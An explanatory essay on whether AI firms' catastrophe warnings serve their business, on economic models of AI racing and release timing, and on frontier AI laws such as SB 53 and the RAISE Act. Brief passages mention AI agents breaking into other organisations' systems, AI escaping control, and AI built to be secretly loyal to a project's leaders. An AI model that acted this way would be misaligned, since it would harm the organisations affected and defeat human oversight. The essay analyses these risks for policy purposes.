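Some employees who stayed have also made statements that could embarrass their firm. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. Their signatures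 are weaker evidence than a resignation, because they risked little by signing and many of them own shares. But a plot involving so many people would be hard to keep secret.

### Would it be a good plot?

Warning the public about AI is a risky way to sell it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has nevertheless rejected calls for a slowdown. The firms' warnings are only one possible cause of the public's concern. Another is that several firms' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that year. But a firm that wanted the public to view it favourably would not choose to add to the alarm.

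Others in the industry seem to agree that fear is bad for business. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that many of them think AI needs "better marketing", a view he rejects. He also told the investor Gavin Baker on X that most of the industry had recently wanted the federal government to override all state regulation of AI. If warning of catastrophe were an obvious way to make money, more firms would probably have tried it. Large firms also disagree about which rules would help them. Alexander notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight AI.

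However, a strategy that hurts an industry can still help one firm in it. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay extra for a supplier with a reputation for caution, while the general alarm hurts firms that sell to consumers. Executives also make mistakes, so warnings that backfired could still have been a deliberate strategy.

In the same exchange, Amodei gave a more specific defence, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million, and that Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. His version of a slowdown would limit only the best models and leave everyone else free to catch up, which he concluded would hurt the frontier developers' business.

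These exemptions answer the charge that compliance costs would crush start-ups, but they answer Doctorow's charge less completely. A common limit on the best models would let the leaders save money by replacing their models less often. Whether the leaders would gain overall depends on how quickly cheaper competitors caught up.

Chinese developers are among the most important of these competitors, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for tighter limits on the chips they can buy. Amodei's stated reason is the danger of powerful AI in the hands of dictatorships. He may well believe it, but the policy would also protect Anthropic's prices. The exemptions for small companies are better evidence of public spirit, because they give Anthropic's competitors an advantage.

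### Motive, truth and effect

Warnings about AI raise three separate questions: whether the speaker believes them, who gains from them, and whether the danger is real. A roofer who says that a roof will leak may be sincere, and will earn money if the owner believes it, but neither fact shows whether the roof is sound.

People who sincerely fear AI can still profit from that belief, and the profit can affect what they do about it. An executive with this fear could support a tax on computing power, public ownership, a ban on frontier training or a testing law. The executive might naturally find the testing law most reasonable because it leaves the company in business, and might not notice the bias. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, describes a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him while he was at Anthropic three years earlier. One person's memory proves little about the firm,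 but it fits mixed motives better than either a plot or pure concern.

Sincerity also doesn't reliably predict conduct, because firms that fear a catastrophe may still race if they expect others to race without them. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin finds this functionally almost the same as an American entrepreneur's openly domineering plan. Outsiders would see both companies hurrying until the end, when the careful one would have to use its lead for safety and the domineering one would use it to gain power.

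The critics' motives need the same scrutiny. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want light regulation are spreading much of the talk of a plot, but acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. LeCun has a company to protect, but he dismissed fears of extinction for years before he founded it, just as Amodei expressed them before he founded his. Their earlier statements suggest that both are sincere, though at least one of them must be wrong about the risk.

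A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. AI company leaders, who gain from talk of rapid progress, were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts, the general public and people with excellent records of predicting world events all expected too little progress. But these predictions were about what AI could do, and nobody can check predictions of extinction in the same way, so the leaders' record gives only limited support to their estimates of that risk.

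People who doubt corporate power still have reason to take the danger seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power each more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and firms took practical precautions. A catastrophic outcome could fall far short of extinction, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

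A speaker's motive matters most when outsiders cannot check the claim. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but only the developer knows how an unreleased model behaved, so the public has to decide how far to trust the developer's account. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. If the firms keep that promise and let the evaluators publish what they find, the public will have less need to guess what executives really believe.

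## Whether more competitors make AI development safer

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about how many firms should build it. Some fear a race between rivals and would feel safer with few developers, or only one. Others fear what a few firms could do with very capable AI if nobody could match them. A merger of two frontier developers would ease the first worry but deepen the second, because it would leave one fewer competitor in the race and one fewer check on the remaining firms.

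### The case for competition

Customers tend to notice a lack of competition first in prices. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) gives the example of the American telegraph in the 1880s, after Western Union had bought up its competitors. Sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England. The example shows what a private monopoly could charge, but it supports competition less than Frazier suggests, because the English service was also a monopoly, run by the state through the British Post Office since 1870.

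One developer estimated that an hour of coding help costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Many customers still pay the higher price. *State of AI* (2026) studied how people use OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. It found that customers used open-weight models for cheap, high-volume work, while OpenAI and Anthropic could charge much more for the tasks customers cared about most. On a test of hard science questions, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, but closed models made the fewest errors. So open-weight models hold down prices behind the frontier, but prices at the frontier depend mainly on whether the leading firms compete with one another.

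Competition can also encourage safety by giving firms reasons to look for faults in rivals' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls these effects "races to the top".

Competition works best at reducing harms that fall on the customer. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its data private, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, firms have weak incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the possible harms from AI fall on people who are not customers.

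Having several suppliers reduces the risk that one fault will stop everything. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) warn in *AI Safety and Competition* that if banks, hospitals and government agencies all depend on a few models, a flaw in one could disrupt them all at once. But extra suppliers help only if their models fail in different ways, and most AI systems now descend from a small set of similar models.

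Some researchers would go further and break up the market for general-purpose models. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent "judge" models rate thousands of specialised models and that a "router" send each question to the most suitable one. A small developer could then win customers by being excellent at one thing. However, a popular router would gain some of the power that large developers lost, because it would decide which developers get customers. Most of the people behind the proposal work at Martian, a company with a commercial interest in it.

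Frazier concedes that having more firms at the frontier may make it more likely that someone loses control of an AI system or that criminals steal one. He accepts that risk because he thinks concentration is certain to do harm, whereas the dangers of new technology are only possible. This reason is weak by itself, because a certain but modest loss, such as high prices, can be better than a small chance of disaster.

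### How much a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the concern that AI firms will race each other. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. It devotes 5 per cent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one firm destroys the value of all the firms.

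Slowing down gives researchers more time to work on safety, and their findings make every later stage less dangerous. In Gan's figures, a year of safety research cuts the later danger by almost two thirds. But a slower firm also spends more months running models that are already dangerous. The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. If safety research produced no findings, V would be negative, and firms would not slow down even if they could all agree to.

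Gan measures danger as hazard, which adds up over time. If the total hazard is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance. If V is 8.3 per cent, one more month of delay by every firm lowers the hazard by 0.083, which reduces that chance to about 73 per cent.

A firm accepts the extra month only if V exceeds a threshold that depends on what the firm loses by waiting. It always loses a little because its profits arrive later. Gan sets this loss, the discount rate r, at 0.25 per cent a month.

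Suppose a common rule makes all N firms wait together. Each loses r and escapes all the danger that the delay removes. Nobody falls behind, so the hurdle is

V ≥ r, or 0.25 per cent.

Now suppose each firm decides alone, but speed brings no commercial reward. A firm that waits still loses r, but it removes only the danger from its own work, which is V/N. It waits if V/N ≥ r, so the hurdle is

V ≥ Nr, or 0.75 per cent with three firms.

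In a race, a firm that waits also becomes less likely to win. Gan supposes that each firm's business is worth 1 and that the commercial leader gets a further prize of 3. Three equal firms each have a one-third chance of the prize, so each expects 1 + 3/3 = 2. A month's head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. If one firm falls a month behind the other two, its chance of the prize drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, and its expected payoff falls by about 0.05, or 2.5 per cent.

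With discounting, the month costs this firm 2.75 per cent, and waiting removes only a third of V. It therefore waits only if V is at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. For any number of firms, the hurdle is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to gain. Here it is 3/6, or one half. The hurdle in the race is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

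In Gan's main case, V is higher when firms are moving faster, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three firms, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two firms racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
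| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a third firm raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and adding a fourth raises it by only 6 more, because four firms already spend everything on capability research except the 5 per cent that Gan reserves for safety. A common rule can provide much of its benefit with a short delay. If it could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

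### Where the 75 per cent comes from

The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 that offers the number, along with the 18-month takeoff and the three firms, "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that racing firms spend half their compute on capability research, and then chooses κ so that this is their best choice. Gan is therefore calculating how large the reward for speed would have to be for firms to race that fast in so much danger, not showing that a prize makes them race.

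Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule would then reduce that chance to about 4 per cent. The racing hurdle would be 1.7 per cent a month, which is seven times the common rule's hurdle, compared with 33 times in the earlier calculation.

The reward for speed also has to be much smaller in the 25 per cent case, or the firms would go faster than Gan assumes. In the 75 per cent case, a year's lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan's formula implies that it multiplies them by only about 1.1 in the 25 per cent case. These values describe very different markets, and nobody has measured how much a year's lead really improves a firm's odds.

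The share of the danger that comes from the reward for speed is also uncertain, because it depends on which of two causes is removed first. In the case where the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, removing the reward lowers it to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If instead each firm is first made to count all the danger from its own work, including the danger to its rivals, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the reward then accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65 per cent.

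In the 25 per cent case, the average falls to 44 per cent, so the harm that firms ignore explains more of the gap than the prize does. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and ignored harm are enough to make firms in the model race at the assumed speed or faster, even without a prize. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is in this range, but it is for a slightly different quantity, because the surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed.

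### If every firm published its findings

Gan finds that requiring every firm to publish each discovery about AI capabilities immediately would slow firms as much as a common rule. All firms would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead by moving faster. Each firm's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's danger. With N firms, each contributes 1/N of the progress and 1/N of the danger, so it compares V/N with r/N, and the hurdle is r again.

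Ordinary open-weight releases do much less. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers often call a model open when they have published its weights but kept the training data and other components private. A rival can run such a model without learning how to build a better one, and the developer keeps whatever lead it had before the release. Gan adds that foreign firms could use published findings to catch up, a possibility the theoretical model leaves out.

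The result also depends on the kind of catastrophe. The catastrophe Gan considers is an AI system that pursues the wrong goals and escapes control. If the main danger were criminals or hostile governments using AI, immediate publication would give them every new discovery, and a slower pace might not make up for that.

### One firm's restraint and extra spending on safety

In Gan's model, if one of three firms slows by itself to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. That is not much less than one firm's proportional share, a third, though Gan stresses how far it falls short of the full improvement.

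The trouble is what it costs the firm. By Gan's formulas, it would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 per cent chance of the prize. The formulas also give these approximate payoffs, where a firm's ordinary business is worth 1:

| | The careful firm | Each of the other two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One slows down alone | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three slow down under a common rule | 1.59 | 1.59 |

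The careful firm gives up about a fifth of what it expected and more than doubles what its rivals expect. All three would do far better under a common rule.

The rivals slow down because each now has a better chance of the prize, and so more to lose in a catastrophe. They might not if the prize were smaller. When three firms are level and one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a firm's ordinary business, but speed up if it is worth less than that. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between these two outcomes.

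Devoting more compute to safety reduces the risk, but firms use part of the gain to go faster. If every firm had to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, while capability research would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would cut the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent. Better safety methods have a similar effect to more safety compute. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent at the old speed, but the firms would speed up and bring it back to 66 per cent. For this reason, Gan doubts that the White House Accord, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety audits, will slow the race.

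Gan has to treat safety spending as a fixed input because the model leaves out revenue from customers. If a firm in the model could choose its safety spending, it would move all the compute it uses for customers to safety, because serving customers earns it nothing. Real developers have large bills to pay in the meantime, so they might respond to a safety requirement by cutting capability research instead of speeding it up.

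### Releasing too early or too late

Choi and colleagues study a later decision, when to release a system that already exists. Two firms each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or spend that period testing and decide in the second. An unsafe technology causes a disaster if released, and the firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. The risks are correlated, so if one firm's technology is unsafe, the other's probably is too. If a firm releases first and its technology is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

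An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the whole market is worth 100 in each period. There is a 60 per cent chance that both technologies are safe and a 40 per cent chance that both are unsafe. Testing always reveals whether they are safe. A disaster costs the firms 175 in liability, which they share if both have released their technologies.

If both firms wait, each expects 0.6 × 50 = 30. If both release at once, each expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 87.5 = −5 in the first period and 30 in the second, for a total of 25. Both firms do better if both wait, but whether they do depends on how much of the market a firm keeps by going first.

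| Market share kept by going first | Payoff from releasing alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 23 | 27 | Both wait |
| 60% | 26 | 24 | Both wait, or both release |
| 75% | 35 | 15 | Both release |

At 75 per cent, each firm does better by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

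At 60 per cent, a firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because it gets 30 by waiting and 26 by releasing. But if it expects its rival to release, it gets 25 by releasing too and only 24 by waiting. Both firms may therefore release early just because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the "fear of missing out". This fear greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too soon. Because it depends on what each firm expects the other to do, a credible promise to wait could be enough to stop them, which would not work at 75 per cent.

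Competition can also make firms release too late, at least from their own point of view. Suppose the first firm keeps 55 per cent of the market and each test catches 91 per cent of unsafe technologies. If both firms wait, each now expects about 24, because one of them may release something dangerous in the second period. If both released immediately, each would get 25. But a firm that lets the other go first and learns from the result can expect 27, so both wait.

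This delay may be good for everyone else. In the example, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent if firms release at once and about 7 per cent if they wait and test. Choi and colleagues show that when a disaster would do enough harm to society, and people care about the two periods about equally, the best outcome is for nobody to release in the first period, even if that looks like too little competition to the firms.

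Liability can correct part of the problem. A firm receives only a share of the benefit of its product, so it should pay the same share of the harm. If consumers gain 3 for every 1 the firm earns, the firm gets a quarter of the benefit and should pay 50 for a disaster that costs society 200. Paying all 200 would make it too cautious. But this rule only aligns the firms' joint interest with the public's, so each firm may still release its product early to get ahead of the other.

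To deal with that, Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first firm's advantage and making the firms' technologies less alike, for example through public support for open-weight models and wider access to compute. They would rather change the conditions of competition than reduce the number of firms. But open weights could also have the opposite effect, because pressure from cheap copies gives leaders a reason to hurry, and a two-period model cannot capture this.

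The basic model leaves out price cuts, since the firms divide the market between them. In an extension, competition lowers profits and benefits consumers by more than the firms lose. An outright race to the bottom then becomes possible under more conditions, so competition can bring both lower prices and earlier releases.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The models describe different decisions, and only some can be used to predict what happens when another firm enters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can change speed at any time, and both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

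| Model | Number of firms | What a firm chooses | What another firm brings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gan | Two to five | One level of capability research for the whole takeoff | Its own compute |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any | How to divide its resources between speed and safety | Nothing new, so each firm gets a smaller share of a fixed pool |
| Choi and colleagues | Two | Whether to release now or test first | No third firm |
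| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two | Its speed at every moment | No third firm |

Gan's main results depend on the debatable assumption that, at a given speed, five firms together are no more dangerous than two. As the number of firms rises, each one is therefore responsible for a smaller share of the danger and cares less about it. One could just as well assume that every firm adds the same amount of danger, as every extra nuclear reactor does.

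Gan tries this too. The hurdle for three firms stays at 8.3 per cent, but by Gan's formula it is about 8.0 per cent for four and 7.5 for five, the same as for two. With more than three firms, each races slightly less hard because it is less likely to win the prize. The total danger still rises with each firm added, from one to five, because each new firm adds its own danger, but greater recklessness does not explain the rise beyond the third firm. Gan calculates the rise in total danger using particular numbers and does not prove that it always occurs.

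Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more danger, but in Polborn's earlier model, adding competitors after the second reduces the danger. The models therefore give little guidance on the more practical question of whether another frontier developer would matter when there are already three or four.

The models also differ on whether danger alone restrains firms. In Choi and colleagues' model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms first release it too early, then too late, and finally all wait. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that firms may race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. Gan's firms race even when the risk is 75 per cent, but only because Gan made the reward for speed large enough to keep them racing. With a fixed reward, they too would generally slow down as the danger grew.

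### Weighing accidents against concentrated power

With a single firm, N is 1 and Gan's racing hurdle falls to r, so an unregulated monopolist would go as slowly as three firms under a perfect common rule. The calculation is right, but the model leaves out a lot. It has no prices, so a monopolist cannot overcharge anyone, and no consumers, so it doesn't count the harm to patients when new medicines arrive four years later. It also omits the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the firms, and counting that harm would be a reason to go even more slowly. It has no politics, so it doesn't account for what the monopolist does with AI that surpasses every human scientist.

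Forethought considers that last problem in its research note on merging all Western work on AGI into one project. The merged project would have no equally expert rival to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders could more easily build AI systems secretly loyal to them, and it could keep its best models for its own use, because no competitor would be selling something similar. It would probably also work closely with the US government, combining two centres of power. Forethought thinks the merger would raise the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship.

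A government could try to prevent this by letting many companies sell access to the project's models, or by barring the project from political lobbying and from investing in the media. But a very powerful project might persuade or force the government to drop these policies. A firm with real rivals has to sell good products to survive, whatever the government's policy.

A merger would not necessarily end the race either, because China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, and thinks nobody should be confident that a merger would be good.

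How to weigh these risks depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance at full speed were 75 per cent and one careful firm could cut it to 6, the merger would be worth a great deal of political risk. If the chance were 5 per cent, the merger could reduce it by at most 5 percentage points. If the merger also made a permanent dictatorship 6 points more likely, it would do more harm than good in the view of someone who thinks such a dictatorship is as bad as a catastrophe. People who agree about everything in Gan's model could therefore still disagree about the merger.

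A rule that applies to every firm could slow the race without removing any of them, but whoever enforces it would also gain power. AI Futures Project prefers, in principle, a rule under which outside experts judge how dangerous each firm is, because it rewards whatever reduces the danger, but acknowledges that a government could abuse these judgements to punish a firm it disliked. It thinks a fixed limit on the compute firms may use for research would be harder to abuse, since the same limit would apply to all of them, although it would slow safe and dangerous work alike.

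## Whether the warnings have helped the largest firms in practice

If warnings of catastrophe had helped the largest AI developers, laws passed in response would bind small rivals, and the large developers would have lobbied for those laws. Voters or legislators would also care less about the harms AI already causes, and the largest firms' market share would grow. Growth in market share would be weak evidence by itself, because the cost of training could also cause it.

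### Attention to present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention on 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). In three online experiments between February and June 2024, some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

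Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
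| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories were a distraction, these numbers would be negative. Only one is, and it just misses statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi correct for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The only change that stays significant after the correction is the +0.18, which is an increase. The headlines did raise readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But in every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

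These results are evidence against the idea that frightening stories make ordinary people forget present harms. They are much weaker evidence about legislators, because a legislature has limited time for hearings, while a participant can rate every risk as serious. Reading five headlines is also far less exposure than three years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

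California's main AI safety law, SB 53, concentrates on catastrophes in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It does not cover harms such as a biased hiring tool. But many groups that campaign on present harms supported it, including the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. They would probably not have done so if they thought the bill was displacing their own causes.

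Events in Europe fit the distraction theory better. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models had begun to apply that August. But the Commission said the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready, and firms had complained for years about the cost of those rules. It might therefore have proposed the delay even without warnings of extinction.

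### Which developers the laws cover

Most of these laws define which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold in the American laws is 10²⁶ operations.

| Law | Who is covered | Largest penalty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
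| SB 53 (California) | Basic duties above 10²⁶ operations, full duties if the developer's revenue also exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | Law since 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025 |

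Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Both must report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. No developer needs a licence, and the state cannot stop a release.

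New York's law is similar but slightly more demanding. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and that large developers must register with a new state office and help fund it. To register, a developer must file a statement of who owns it and where it operates. An unregistered developer faces a fine of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes, which would be a small amount for a firm of that size.

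These thresholds leave out some strong competitors. DeepSeek's V3, the cheap Chinese model of late 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models that met California's thresholds, all from large firms such as OpenAI and xAI.

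More models will cross a fixed compute threshold as developers use more compute. The Assembly committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much as those of 2023. Start-ups that cross the threshold will still have only the basic duties in California and New York until their revenue passes $500 million. Those owned by a large company are an exception, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. From 2027, a state agency must advise California's legislature each year on whether to change the definitions.

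SB 1047 would have been harder on newcomers. It had no revenue test, so a start-up with rich investors and no sales could have been subject to all its requirements. Developers would have needed outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Of the three American bills, it came closest to a rule that could exclude a rival, although few start-ups could spend $100 million on one training run.

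### What the rules cost

Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the law adds little to their costs. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest firm subject to the law's full duties, and Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on compute for a model could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat offence.

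The start-up in the earlier example, which faced a $15 million bill for tests and audits, would not have the full duties under SB 53. The final law does not require anyone to be audited.

SB 53 could still give one large firm an advantage over another. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Anthropic might gain from SB 53 in this way, because it already published a safety policy and long reports on its models. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic described much the same effect as a public benefit, arguing that without the law developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

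### How the bills became weaker

SB 53 lost many of its stronger provisions on the way through the legislature. According to the Assembly committee, legislators made these changes to meet opponents' concerns:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for full duties from $100 million to $500 million.
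- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- They removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers.
- They let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public reports.

New York's bill changed in the same direction. Its penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The original bill covered frontier models with more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version adopted California's revenue test, so a developer with an expensive model but little revenue is now exempt from the full duties, which suggests the legislature was not trying to protect incumbents.

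The clearest request to regulate small developers came from opponents of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote that the bill should regulate models according to their risk rather than their developers' size. They pointed to DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. Large technology companies belong to both associations, so a critic could see the request as an attempt to burden those companies' rivals.

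Other explanations are more innocent. The experts Governor Gavin Newsom asked to study frontier models also advised against thresholds based on developer size. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as expensive ones. The associations also asked for lower penalties and 60 days to correct violations, so they were mainly trying to lighten the law for their own members.

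### What firms said and what they supported

A developer's public warnings do not predict which laws it will support. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, however, in a letter on SB 53, Anthropic complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

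Anthropic has since supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. In the June 2026 essay, Amodei goes beyond disclosure and proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

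Anthropic has pressed for stricter rules while other developers have resisted them, so it is hard to identify a single industry strategy. It is also more reasonable to suspect Anthropic of using regulation to exclude competitors than to suspect OpenAI, Google or Meta, because a firm that fought SB 1047 can't have been relying on it for that purpose.

### What policy experts saw

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in early 2024, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of the 17 worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if the outcome goes against the public interest.

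Most of the specialists feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. They mentioned attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold. Only three discussed firms using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet built a large enough AI business to need protection, a reason that is much weaker now that Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument.

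The specialists most often named agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence (15 of the 17 interviews), followed by advocacy such as private meetings with officials (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). Agenda-setting includes telling policymakers that regulation would let China win. It also includes promoting a firm's own safety policy as a model for the law; one example given was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 later required every large developer to publish a broadly similar document. In this case a firm that warned of catastrophe got much of what it wanted, but the law imposed only a mild duty on large developers and did not create a barrier to small ones.

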